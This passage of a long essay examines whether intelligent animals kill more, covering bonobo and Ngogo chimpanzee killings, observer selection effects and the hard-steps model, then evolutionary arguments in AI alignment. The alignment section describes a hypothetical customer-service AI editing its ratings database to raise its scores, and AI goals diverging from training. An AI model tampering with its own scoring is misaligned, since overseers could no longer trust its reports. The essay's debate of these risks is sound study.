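The nearest case happened at Kokolopori in August 2024, as Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) describe in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. Four females and a male attacked a female from a neighbouring group. Fifteen minutes later, observers saw a young bonobo from the attackers' group carrying the victim's 52-day-old infant. An adolescent male handled the infant roughly and dropped her, before his mother took over her care. The infant died the next day. The male's mother may not have had enough milk, and observers saw no obviously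 fatal injuries on the infant.

Gareta García and colleagues consider the death a by-product of the attack rather than a typical infanticide. Gómez and colleagues would presumably have counted it as violence, since they included accidental injuries and abandonment. Majolo and colleagues probably would not have, since they counted infanticide only when an adult killed the infant. When killings are this rare, the decision to count or exclude a single death can change how a study classifies a species.

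Chimpanzees and bonobos therefore seem to have similar rates of everyday aggression but very different rates of killing, which fits Majolo and colleagues' finding that the two rates are only weakly linked. The contrast is good evidence that an ape can be highly intelligent without often killing its own kind.

### The killings at Ngogo

The clearest evidence that violence can change while intelligence stays the same comes from the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to trace how the largest known community of wild chimpanzees split. The community began to separate into two clusters in 2015 and had formed two distinct groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times, killing at least seven adult males and 17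 infants.

Some news reports give a higher total. Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) gives 28, which includes four killings after the study period. Many other chimpanzees have disappeared, so the real number may be higher still.

Nobody knows exactly why the community split. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports that several adult males who may have held the community together died the year before the split began. The male hierarchy also changed in 2015. By 2018, the Western group had 83 members and the Central group had 107.

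The smaller Western group made the lethal attacks. In ASU News' *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026), the researcher Kevin Lee describes it as the more cohesive of the two groups and says it drove the Central group out of much of the territory they had shared. How well the attackers worked together therefore mattered more than how many there were.

The chimpanzees did not become more intelligent between 2014 and 2018, but their relationships changed. Intelligence may still have helped them remember who belonged to which side and find outnumbered victims, but it cannot explain why they began to kill animals they had once lived with.

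Killing can also bring benefits that would lead natural selection to favour it. Before the split, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed members of neighbouring communities and took over some of their land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression and territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees* reports that the Ngogo females then had more young and that more infants survived. Selection can favour the behaviour even if the animals do not understand these benefits.

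Many people have compared the killings to human conflict. John Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees since 1995 and co-wrote the paper, interprets them differently, according to Dunn (2026) in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*. The paper makes a limited claim about humans. As Oxford's Department of Statistics summarises it, chimpanzees have no language, ethnicity or shared ideology, so changes in social relationships may be enough to divide a group and lead to violence.

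If chimpanzees can turn on former companions without an ideology, it seems reasonable to conclude that this kind of conflict does not require one. But the chimpanzee case does not show how much ideology contributes to human wars, where people often fight strangers on government orders.

Ngogo is also a single, very unusual case. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that the community was exceptionally large and that the researchers estimate a split like this may occur only once every 500 years. Biologists saw something similar at Gombe in the 1970s, but they still debate that case, partly because researchers there had given the chimpanzees food.

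### The data that would settle the question

To find out whether intelligent animals are more violent, biologists would need to measure both traits directly in the same species. Several tests of problem-solving would be a better measure of intelligence than brain size alone. For violence, the best measure would be the number of killings per 1,000 animals per year of observation, with separate figures for infants, members of the same group and outsiders. Using a rate would remove the effect of lifespan and adjust for some species being observed more than others.

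The dataset would need to record diet, group size, territory and population density for each intelligent lineage and its less intelligent relatives, since any of these might affect both intelligence and violence. It should also cover several populations of each species, because one group of chimpanzees or bonobos can be unrepresentative of its species.

The weaker the link between intelligence and killing, the more species a study would need to detect it. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 independent observations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 194. Related species are not fully independent, so the number of species would have to be higher.

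An easier first step would be to add brain size and lifespan to the data that Gómez and colleagues collected, since biologists have already measured the brains of many mammals. If larger-brained species killed more often after allowing for lifespan, social life, territory and shared ancestry, this would be the first broad evidence that intelligence and lethal violence are linked. Biologists would then have to work out which came first. If several hundred species showed no such link, any general effect of brain size on killing among mammals would probably be small.

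## How being observers biases what we can infer

Studying evolution on a planet where it has produced observers creates an observation selection effect, which more data on mammals would not remove. This effect limits what people can learn from Earth about how easily intelligence evolves, and perhaps about the temperament that goes with it.

### Intelligence and sonar

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare the possibility that evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets that have life with the possibility that this takes so much luck that it happens on only one such planet in 10^1000. As long as the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere, everyone who asks which possibility is true will find that it evolved on their own planet, so they cannot infer the answer from that fact alone.

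In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of talk slides, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, Earth would probably have no bats or dolphins that use it, and people would still be here to notice that it was missing. Its presence is therefore evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Suppose sonar exists either on 1 per cent of the planets with observers or on all of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second 100 times as probable as the first.

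Aggression could resemble either example. If peaceful ancestors would have been just as likely to produce people who study evolution, human aggression is the same kind of evidence as sonar. If only aggressive ancestors could have done so, every observer would find aggression in their own past, however rare it was among intelligent animals elsewhere.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can learn something from when we evolved that we can't learn from the fact that we evolved at all. Biologists cannot calculate how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. It might take much less time than the life of a star like the Sun, much more, or about the same.

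Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, and Carter assumed that the Sun would keep the planet habitable for a total of about 10 billion years. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains what he inferred from this. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because Carter thought the two timescales were unrelated. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available. On this view, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do usually produce them late.

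His model assumes that evolution has to pass n "hard steps" in order. Each step has the same chance of happening every year, and that chance is so small that the average wait is longer than the planet's habitable window, T. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this with throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available. With several steps these chances multiply, so the chance of completing all n by time t is:

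P(finished by t) ≈ C × t^n

C is a tiny number that depends on how hard the steps are. Observers exist only where evolution finished in time, so the relevant question is when it finishes on those planets. C then cancels out:

P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t / T)^n

average finishing time = nT / (n + 1)

With five hard steps, the average finishing time is 5T/6. Only 1 in 32 successful planets would finish in the first half of the window. If Earth's window lasts 5.6 billion years, the average finishing time is about 4.7 billion years after the planet formed, close to the actual 4.6 billion. The steps would be a little over 0.9 billion years apart on average.

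Turning the formula round gives an estimate of the number of steps:

n = time already passed / time left

Carter originally thought Earth would stay habitable for about 5 billion more years, which gives roughly one step. Later studies suggested the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1 billion years, which gives between four and five steps. Carter therefore revised his estimate to between four and eight, favouring five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars. In some climate models, Earth stays habitable for another 1.9 billion years, which would reduce the estimate to between two and three.

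Fewer hard steps would not necessarily mean more observers. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that intelligence could be extremely rare even if it required only one hard step, because the model sets no limit on how improbable that step is.

The timing of a step does not show how hard it was, either. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and only the successes are reported. Among people who succeed, locks that would normally take one, ten or a hundred hours all take about the same time on average. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take them about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who ran out of time is not counted. For the same reason, the last stage of human evolution could have been wildly improbable even though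 it took only a few million years.

Under the model, if there were 20 hard steps, the chance of completing them as early as humans did would be only about 2 per cent. Extraordinary luck therefore cannot explain hundreds of separate advances in intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has probably happened since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, because two in so short a time would be very unlikely.

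But luck does not always affect the timing. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) extends the model to include "try-once" steps, which a planet either passes at once or never passes. Such steps reduce the number of planets that succeed without changing when they succeed. Temperament could matter in this way. If the first group-living animals in a lineage had to tolerate one another or their lineage would never build a civilisation, we could not tell this from the date of human origins.

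### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues accept that Earth's history looks much as Carter's model predicts. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the average gap between them is about 0.84 billion years. But they propose that none of these steps was improbable, and that each was delayed until the environment allowed it.

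Oxygen is the main example. Humans need at least 53 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until 420 to 400 million years ago, when about 91 per cent of Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires, which early industry depended on, need about 88 per cent. Complex cells and animals can manage with much less, but probably could not have evolved before oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, more than two billion years ago. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed, but one reason is that a planet can take billions of years to accumulate oxygen.

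Each step may seem to have happened only once because other origins occurred and disappeared. The structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae come from bacteria that moved into a complex cell over a billion years ago, and for a long time this seemed to be a unique event. Biologists then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably know nothing about them.

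The first lineage to evolve a trait can also stop others from evolving it. Mills and colleagues suggest that early oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals had fully evolved the same chemistry. Humans may have outcompeted Neanderthals in a similar way. If so, human-level intelligence could be unique on Earth because humans removed their competitors, and its uniqueness would be weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve.

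Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the delays. After photosynthesis evolved, for example, oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to accumulate. If Δ is the total time during which the next step was impossible, the expected date of the last step becomes:

average finishing time = (nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson sets T at about 5.7 billion years and Δ at 1.5 billion, which lowers the best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three. The most likely candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from their closest relatives.

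Humans are the hardest case for the alternative to explain. Watson sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen explains why none appeared before then, but not why one took so long to appear afterwards. Still, 400 million years is only about 7 per cent of Earth's habitable window, so the wait is not strong evidence that the last step was improbable.

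Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and they accept that the improbable steps may have been geological. For example, oxygen might never build up on some planets.

The disagreement matters for temperament because it affects how unusual our ancestors may have been. If Carter is right, they made evolutionary steps that almost every lineage fails to make, and any trait that improved their chances could be far more common in our ancestry than among intelligent animals in general. If Mills and colleagues are right, many lineages would make those steps once conditions allowed, so there is less reason to expect a large difference.

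### Evidence from outside our own ancestry

The existence of observers guarantees that intelligence evolved in their own line of descent, but not that it evolved in any other. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give special weight to intelligence that evolved outside human ancestry, as in crows, elephants and octopuses. People could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence is the same kind of evidence as sonar. It counts against the idea that evolution needs extraordinary luck to get from a very simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use.

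The repeated evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show that the simple nervous system was easy to evolve. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, before the ancestors of humans and octopuses separated. Suppose that only one planet in a billion ever gets animals with a nervous system that can grow into a large brain, but that several intelligent lineages evolve on every planet that does. Observers on those planets would all see several origins of intelligence. They could correctly conclude that intelligence evolves easily from such an ancestor, but not that it evolves easily from the first living cells.

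This bias applies to the traits of any human ancestor, however many descendants inherited them. The selection happened once, in a lineage that had to exist for people to exist, and the descendants only inherited the result. Some of these traits may be hard to recognise, such as a gene that later made large brains possible. Shared surroundings raise the same problem. Mammals and birds evolved their largest brains after an asteroid impact killed most of the dinosaurs, so both may have benefited from the same accident.

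Shulman concludes that three explanations remain open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows or octopuses and humans, or their shared ancestor may have had an unusually promising nervous system.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence about violence. Gómez and colleagues inferred high rates of killing for the ancestors of primates and apes. Those animals were our ancestors, so their temperament may have helped make observers possible. The low rates recorded in whales avoid this bias, at least where whales evolved their habits after separating from our lineage. If chimpanzees and humans inherited the habit of killing neighbours from a common ancestor, the chimpanzee evidence is no freer of the bias than the human evidence, but it avoids the bias if chimpanzees evolved the habit after the two lineages split.

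### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how people should take their own existence into account. Under one leading rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class. Its main rival adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which observers should also count their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

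Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story about a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has their own room, and the rooms are numbered from 1. Someone who knows all this then learns that their room is one of the first ten. The table shows the probability of heads under each rule.

| | Before seeing the room number | After seeing it |
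|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the room number is strong evidence for heads, because heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only 1 per cent there. Under SIA, tails is initially favoured 100 to 1 because it creates 100 times as many people, and the room number exactly cancels that advantage.

The two rules give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not favour easy evolution over hard, because every member of the class will find that intelligence evolved. People then have to look at details such as evolutionary timing and the intelligence of octopuses, and their conclusions will still depend partly on their prior beliefs. Under SIA, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000,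 enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence.

SIA seems to favour worlds where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly, rather than worlds where it evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and an earlier civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans appeared.

Many people find it suspicious that a rule can settle a question about biology with so little biological evidence. As Shulman and Bostrom note, SIA also implies that anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like them should be certain that there are. SSA's answers, meanwhile, can depend on the choice of reference class, so neither rule is secure enough to rely on alone.

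### When temperament affects who becomes an observer

Suppose that a share a of all intelligent lineages is aggressive. An aggressive lineage has a chance s of eventually producing observers, meaning beings who study their own origins, and a peaceful lineage has a chance r. The aggressive share among the lineages that produce observers is then:

as / (as + (1 − a)r)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fifth of intelligent lineages are aggressive (a = 0.2), and observers arise in 40% of aggressive lineages (s = 0.4) and 5% of peaceful ones (r = 0.05). The aggressive share of lineages with observers is then 0.08 / 0.12, or about 0.67. If s and r swap values, it falls to 0.01 / 0.33, or about 0.03. Observers would mostly have an aggressive history in the first case and a peaceful one in the second, even though the same share of intelligent lineages is aggressive in both.

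If s and r are equal, the formula gives a, so there is no bias. This holds even if both are one in a billion, so the rarity of observers does not by itself distort what they find out about temperament. Bias arises only if temperament affects the chance of producing observers or is correlated with something else that does. Group living could be such a factor. Gómez and colleagues found more killing in social mammals than in solitary ones, and solitary animals can hardly build up a shared body of knowledge. Aggressive lineages might then produce more observers even if fighting contributed nothing.

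Nobody knows which of the two chances is larger. In Gavrilets's model, rivalry between groups makes their members better at working together, which suggests that s is larger. Wrangham's account of self-domestication suggests the reverse, at least for impulsive aggression, because people who respond to insults with violence would struggle to run a laboratory together. Both could be right, since hostility towards outsiders and violence within a group may have opposite effects.

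This uncertainty makes it very hard to draw conclusions about intelligent animals from human history. Even if we knew that two-thirds of all observing lineages were aggressive, the aggressive share of all intelligent lineages would be 20 per cent if s were eight times r, but 94 per cent if r were eight times s.

The choice between the two rules matters here too. Suppose two people agree that s is 0.4 and r is 0.05 but disagree about how many intelligent lineages are aggressive. The table shows what each would expect from 1,000 intelligent lineages.

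| | If 20% are aggressive | If 80% are aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive lineages with observers | 80 | 320 |
| Peaceful lineages with observers | 40 | 10 |
| Aggressive share of lineages with observers | 67% | 97% |

For simplicity, suppose every observing lineage contains the same number of observers. If humans count as aggressive, then under SSA we compare the share of observers who are in aggressive species, which is 97 per cent on the higher estimate and 67 per cent on the lower, so our history favours the higher estimate by a factor of only about 1.5. Under SIA, we compare the number of such observers, a ratio of 320 to 80, which gives a factor of 4. An unbiased choice from all intelligent lineages would give the same factor (80 per cent against 20 per cent), so SIA cancels the bias completely in this example. Someone who accepts SIA can treat the human case much like any other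 single case, while someone who accepts SSA alone should learn less from it.

### Civilisations that destroy themselves

The best-known claim that temperament decides which civilisations exist comes from Sagan and Newman. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that other civilisations would have filled the galaxy with self-copying probes, so the absence of probes showed that none existed. Sagan and Newman wrote their 1983 paper to oppose this argument, as *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) explains. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves, leaving the galaxy to more restrained ones. Sagan still held a similar view in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote that some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done", while others perish.

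If this is true, we can infer very little from it about human temperament. A civilisation needs science before it can build weapons able to destroy it, so its members become observers first. People studied evolution for decades before anyone built a nuclear bomb. Self-destruction of this kind therefore changes neither s nor r, and an aggressive species would have time to wonder about its own aggression.

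Differences in survival could make old civilisations more peaceful than young ones, even if no civilisation ever changed its character. Suppose that 67 per cent of new technological civilisations are aggressive, and that 1 per cent of these survive an early dangerous period, compared with 50 per cent of the peaceful ones. Only about 4 per cent of the survivors would then be aggressive. Finding a peaceful ancient civilisation would therefore not show that intelligence makes civilisations peaceful.

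Nobody has seen a civilisation destroy itself, so we do not know whether aggression has this effect. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), the writer David Brin points out that Sagan had clear political and moral motives for making the claim while he was warning about nuclear winter. Those motives do not make the claim false, but there are other reasons to doubt it. A peaceful civilisation could destroy itself by accident, for example with an engineered disease. An aggressive one might conquer its whole planet and have nobody left to fight.

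Self-destruction could explain the silence of the galaxy only if it were almost universal, and Vallstrom's restraint has the same weakness. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises this objection and argues that there may well be no other civilisations in the observable universe, in which case we can't infer anything from the silence about how civilisations behave. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that rapid growth cannot last, so slow-growing civilisations could still exist. A civilisation could grow too fast for its resources without being violent.

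Selection might even reverse once civilisations began to spread. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that competition among colonists would favour those who expand fastest, because they would soon outnumber the slower ones. Colonists can expand without fighting, but a species that takes every available star would leave little room for others.

Restraint at home also does not rule out violence towards strangers. According to *“First in, last out” solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sagan and Newman thought that a restrained civilisation would try to destroy any life that did not accept the same limits on growth. The paper itself proposes that the first civilisation to travel between stars wipes out the others without noticing, as builders might destroy an anthill. So even if Sagan and Newman are right about who survives, the survivors may not be safe to meet.

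### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

A disaster that would have prevented humans from existing cannot appear in human history. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, shows how this can make the past look safer than it was. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the probability that our lineage survives it. People who exist afterwards should expect to find such a catastrophe in their past with probability:

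PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković uses the example of a volcanic eruption similar to the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which, on one speculative hypothesis, reduced the human population to about 1,000. If the probability of such an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the probability that humans survive it (Q) is 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.09 that survivors find one in their past. Survivors who used the frequency of past eruptions as their estimate would understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the event, no observer would ever find one in their past, so its absence from the record would not be evidence of safety.

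The record could understate violence in the same way. If aggression often drove early human populations to extinction, we would have to descend from a population that survived, and its history would make aggression seem less dangerous than it was.

This bias is serious only for disasters that almost nobody survives. If Q were 0.9 instead of 0.1, survivors would expect to find the catastrophe in their past with probability 0.47, close to the true 0.5. Most wars leave many survivors on both sides, so the bias should barely affect ordinary rates of killing. It also hides only disasters on the path that led to observers. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* may have contributed to their extinction. We can find evidence of that extinction because our existence did not depend on their survival.

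Catastrophes may also have helped produce us. Ćirković notes that only a narrow range of asteroid sizes would have led to humans at the present date. A much smaller asteroid might have spared the dinosaurs, while a much larger one might have killed our ancestors too. Some scientists conclude that intelligent life must be rare, because few planets would have had just the right disasters. Ćirković objects that observers would find a suitable series of disasters behind them whatever the usual rate was, so we cannot tell from Earth's past whether its own rate is typical.

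### What other planets could show

Planets without observers would be especially informative, because their histories did not have to produce observers. Astronomers can already compare some physical conditions. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for instance, seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Sun, although it is about twice as old. Ćirković infers that any Earth-like planet there would suffer far more impacts than Earth has.

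Oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets could help decide between Carter's model and its rival. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, Watson expects telescopes will almost certainly not find another atmosphere like Earth's, even if simple life is common. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, and signs of technology to be common too if no later step is improbable. Oxygen alone would not be decisive, because it can also build up without life. Watson recommends looking for methane as well, since the two gases react and would not last long together unless something kept replacing them.

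None of this would show how intelligent animals behave. To learn that, researchers would need to study such animals on many planets, including planets where no civilisation arose. Suppose they found 20 aggressive intelligent lineages, 8 of which had produced observers, and 80 peaceful ones, 4 of which had. They could then estimate s as 8/20, or 0.4, and r as 4/80, or 0.05, and use these estimates to correct for the bias.

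A radio message from another civilisation would be much less useful for this purpose. Civilisations that last a million years have far more time to send messages than those that last a century, so the first one people heard from would probably be old. If it was peaceful, that could mean intelligence leads to peace, or that the violent civilisations had already died. The remains of civilisations that died young would help tell these explanations apart, particularly if they showed whether war was the cause.

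## How AI alignment arguments use the evolutionary record

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field often appeal to human evolution. Their usual argument is about the gap between what natural selection favoured in our ancestors and what people now want, and it has little to do with violence.

### Contraception and sweeteners

In human ancestors, natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food, which supplied energy, and a desire for sex, which led to children. Our ancestors did not need to want descendants for their own sake, or to know what a gene was. People now understand reproduction very well, and many use contraception. Few men are eager to donate sperm, although a donor can have dozens of children with almost no effort.

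AI developers also select by results. They score the outputs of a neural network, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, to improve the score. The developers choose how to score the network, but they do not write its motives. A trained AI may therefore come to want something other than what its developers trained it for, just as humans came to want things other than descendants.

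The best-known current version of this argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of their examples is sucralose. A liking for sugar helped our ancestors get enough energy, but humans later invented this sweetener, which supplies almost none. Someone who knew only that selection favoured well-fed animals would hardly have predicted that. They think a superintelligent AI's goals would be just as hard to predict from its training, and that people would probably not survive its pursuit of them.

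Their argument also needs instrumental convergence to show that an AI would seek control, because the evolutionary comparison is meant to show only that it may have goals nobody intended. Even if the comparison fails, people could still give an AI a harmful goal by mistake, as Russell fears.

### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in areas far beyond their training. He means areas that would let them reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He expects that whatever made the systems behave well in training will not carry over, so their alignment will fail at the same point.

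Alignment arguments again use human history as a model for AI. Soares points out that people reached the Moon without first undergoing generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Brains that had evolved for foraging were good enough at physics. But the link between human desires and reproduction weakened as people gained more options.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation for why abilities would carry over to new situations better than goals. Someone with a wrong belief will make wrong predictions, and in Yudkowsky's phrase reality "hits back". For example, an engineer who misunderstands metal fatigue will eventually see a bridge crack. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the designer's wishes in every training case but departs from them elsewhere.

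Suppose developers train an AI to help customers and score it by customer ratings. In a thousand training conversations, an AI whose goal is to help and one whose goal is high ratings behave identically, so the developers cannot tell them apart by their scores. Later the AI discovers that it can edit the ratings database. If its goal is high ratings, that goal does not rest on a factual mistake, so learning more about the world will not correct it and will only make the AI better at raising its ratings.

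Other researchers, including Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, expect an AI's alignment to generalize further than its abilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to engineer a plague but is firmly against doing so. If an AI acquired human preferences, it would likewise have views about actions that nobody can yet perform.

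This is a good reason to think that an AI could learn what people want, since that is a factual matter and evidence can correct mistakes about it, but a weaker reason to think the AI would want the same things. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without sharing them. So the objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's explanation, which implies that more knowledge would not correct a wrong goal. But the explanation doesn't show how often training produces such a goal.

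### Whether humans are a failure

Some critics deny that humans have departed from what selection favoured. According to Byrnes's summary, Kaj Sotala thinks selection gave people particular drives that they still have, such as liking sweet food, eating when hungry and enjoying sex.

On this view, reproductive fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself the thing selected. Dark peppered moths survived better than pale ones when soot darkened the trees near English industrial towns, and pale moths did better again when the air became cleaner. The fitter moths spread in both periods, but selection favoured a different colour in each. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, applies the same reasoning to cattle. It is more natural to say that a farmer who breeds from the best milkers selects for milk than for "fitness",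 even though those cows leave the most calves.

Sotala's description seems more accurate than the claim that evolution trained humans to maximise their descendants, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI. People still have a taste for sweetness, and sucralose satisfies it without supplying the energy that made the taste useful. Similarly, developers might reward an AI for pleasing answers because such answers are usually helpful. If the AI still wanted to please after it had stopped being helpful, the developers would still have a problem.

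Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges how well evolution aligned humans by counting copies of their genes. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape, and contraception is a minor detail. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out.

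Cannell recognises that an observation selection effect guarantees our own lineage's survival, so he looks for failures in other lineages. But the lack of ruins from other species is weak evidence. Humans seem to be the only species on Earth that has built a civilisation, and if so, there would be no such ruins however dangerous civilisation was to reproduction.

Readers who replied to Cannell objected to the score itself. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the species grows. Suppose carriers of a gene have 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but the gene lowers the whole population's fertility as it spreads, by a fifth once everybody has it. The gene would still go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 190 generations, and the species would be worse off. By this relative standard, a couple who could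 raise five children and choose to have one are doing badly, even if their species numbers eight billion.

Cannell replies that the exact measure is unimportant, because people fear extinction from AI, and humans score far above zero by any measure. That is a fair answer to anyone who cites evolution as a case of total failure, but the score may fall. Byrnes notes that most countries are now well below the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations stable, and that technology is still changing how people live.

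This dispute has no clear answer because evolution did not intend anything. Whether humans count as a success or a failure depends on the standard people choose. AI developers do have intentions, which the systems they build could fail to meet.

### What each generation loses

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but thinks the cause does not apply to AI. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned during their lives is lost. Their offspring inherit their genes but have to start learning again. Culture let humans pass some of their knowledge on.

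Pope makes a rough estimate of how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Natural selection takes about one step per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. On this account, humans advanced so quickly because culture began to preserve some of the huge amount of learning that had previously been lost.

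AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run. To waste as much learning as evolution does, they would have to train a system for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and begin again. Pope cites OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developers predicted some of its performance from models trained with a thousand to ten thousand times less computation. He compares evolution to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing about the safety of their own cars from the explosions.

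Byrnes replies that besides passing knowledge on, humans generate new ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest. Mathematicians shut in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outside engineer to improve them. An AI that could run this whole cycle by itself might also go far beyond its training, even if its developers had never wasted any learning.

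Pope allows that progress could be sudden if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own data, for example by running biology experiments very quickly. But he expects smaller jumps than the one humans got from culture, and he thinks developers could study weaker versions of both processes first. Byrnes sees the need for new data as less of a limit than Pope does, because a scientist with good judgement may learn more from old papers than a poor scientist learns from a new experiment.

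Their disagreement is therefore about how AI systems learn, and evidence from the human past cannot settle it. But Pope's calculation weakens the argument from suddenness, because if a backlog of wasted learning caused the human jump, the jump is not evidence that intelligence in general arrives suddenly.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope also rejects the contraception example. AI researchers worry that a system will behave well in training and badly once people start to use it. But modern people grew up in the modern world, and their brains learned from it. They did not learn on the African savannah and then move to a city. Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same design. The difference between them shows that the same design can learn different things from different surroundings, not that a trained mind changes its goals when it meets something new.

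He thinks the way a person learns values is a better comparison. The brain's systems for pleasure and pain correspond to the developer's score, and the person's adult values to the values the AI ends up with.

People do not pursue pleasure above everything else. Byrnes points out that he has no wish to take cocaine, though it would strongly stimulate his brain's reward system. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them blissfully indifferent to their children. Some people do become addicted, but values learned in one setting can survive the discovery of an easier source of reward. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give an AI lasting values, though it also means that the reward did not produce a simple wish for more reward.

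This comparison draws on billions of people, whereas human intelligence evolved only once. But those people all have the same kind of brain and nearly the same innate drives, so for a question about learning systems in general, they are no more independent than twenty closely related species.

Pope's point about separate training runs is correct for an individual, but part of the original worry remains. Human drives stayed roughly the same while the world changed, and a liking for sugar that helped foragers now contributes to diabetes. Developers could face a similar problem if they kept the same scoring method while their AI systems moved into new kinds of work, even if they trained each system from scratch.

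### A designer in place of evolution

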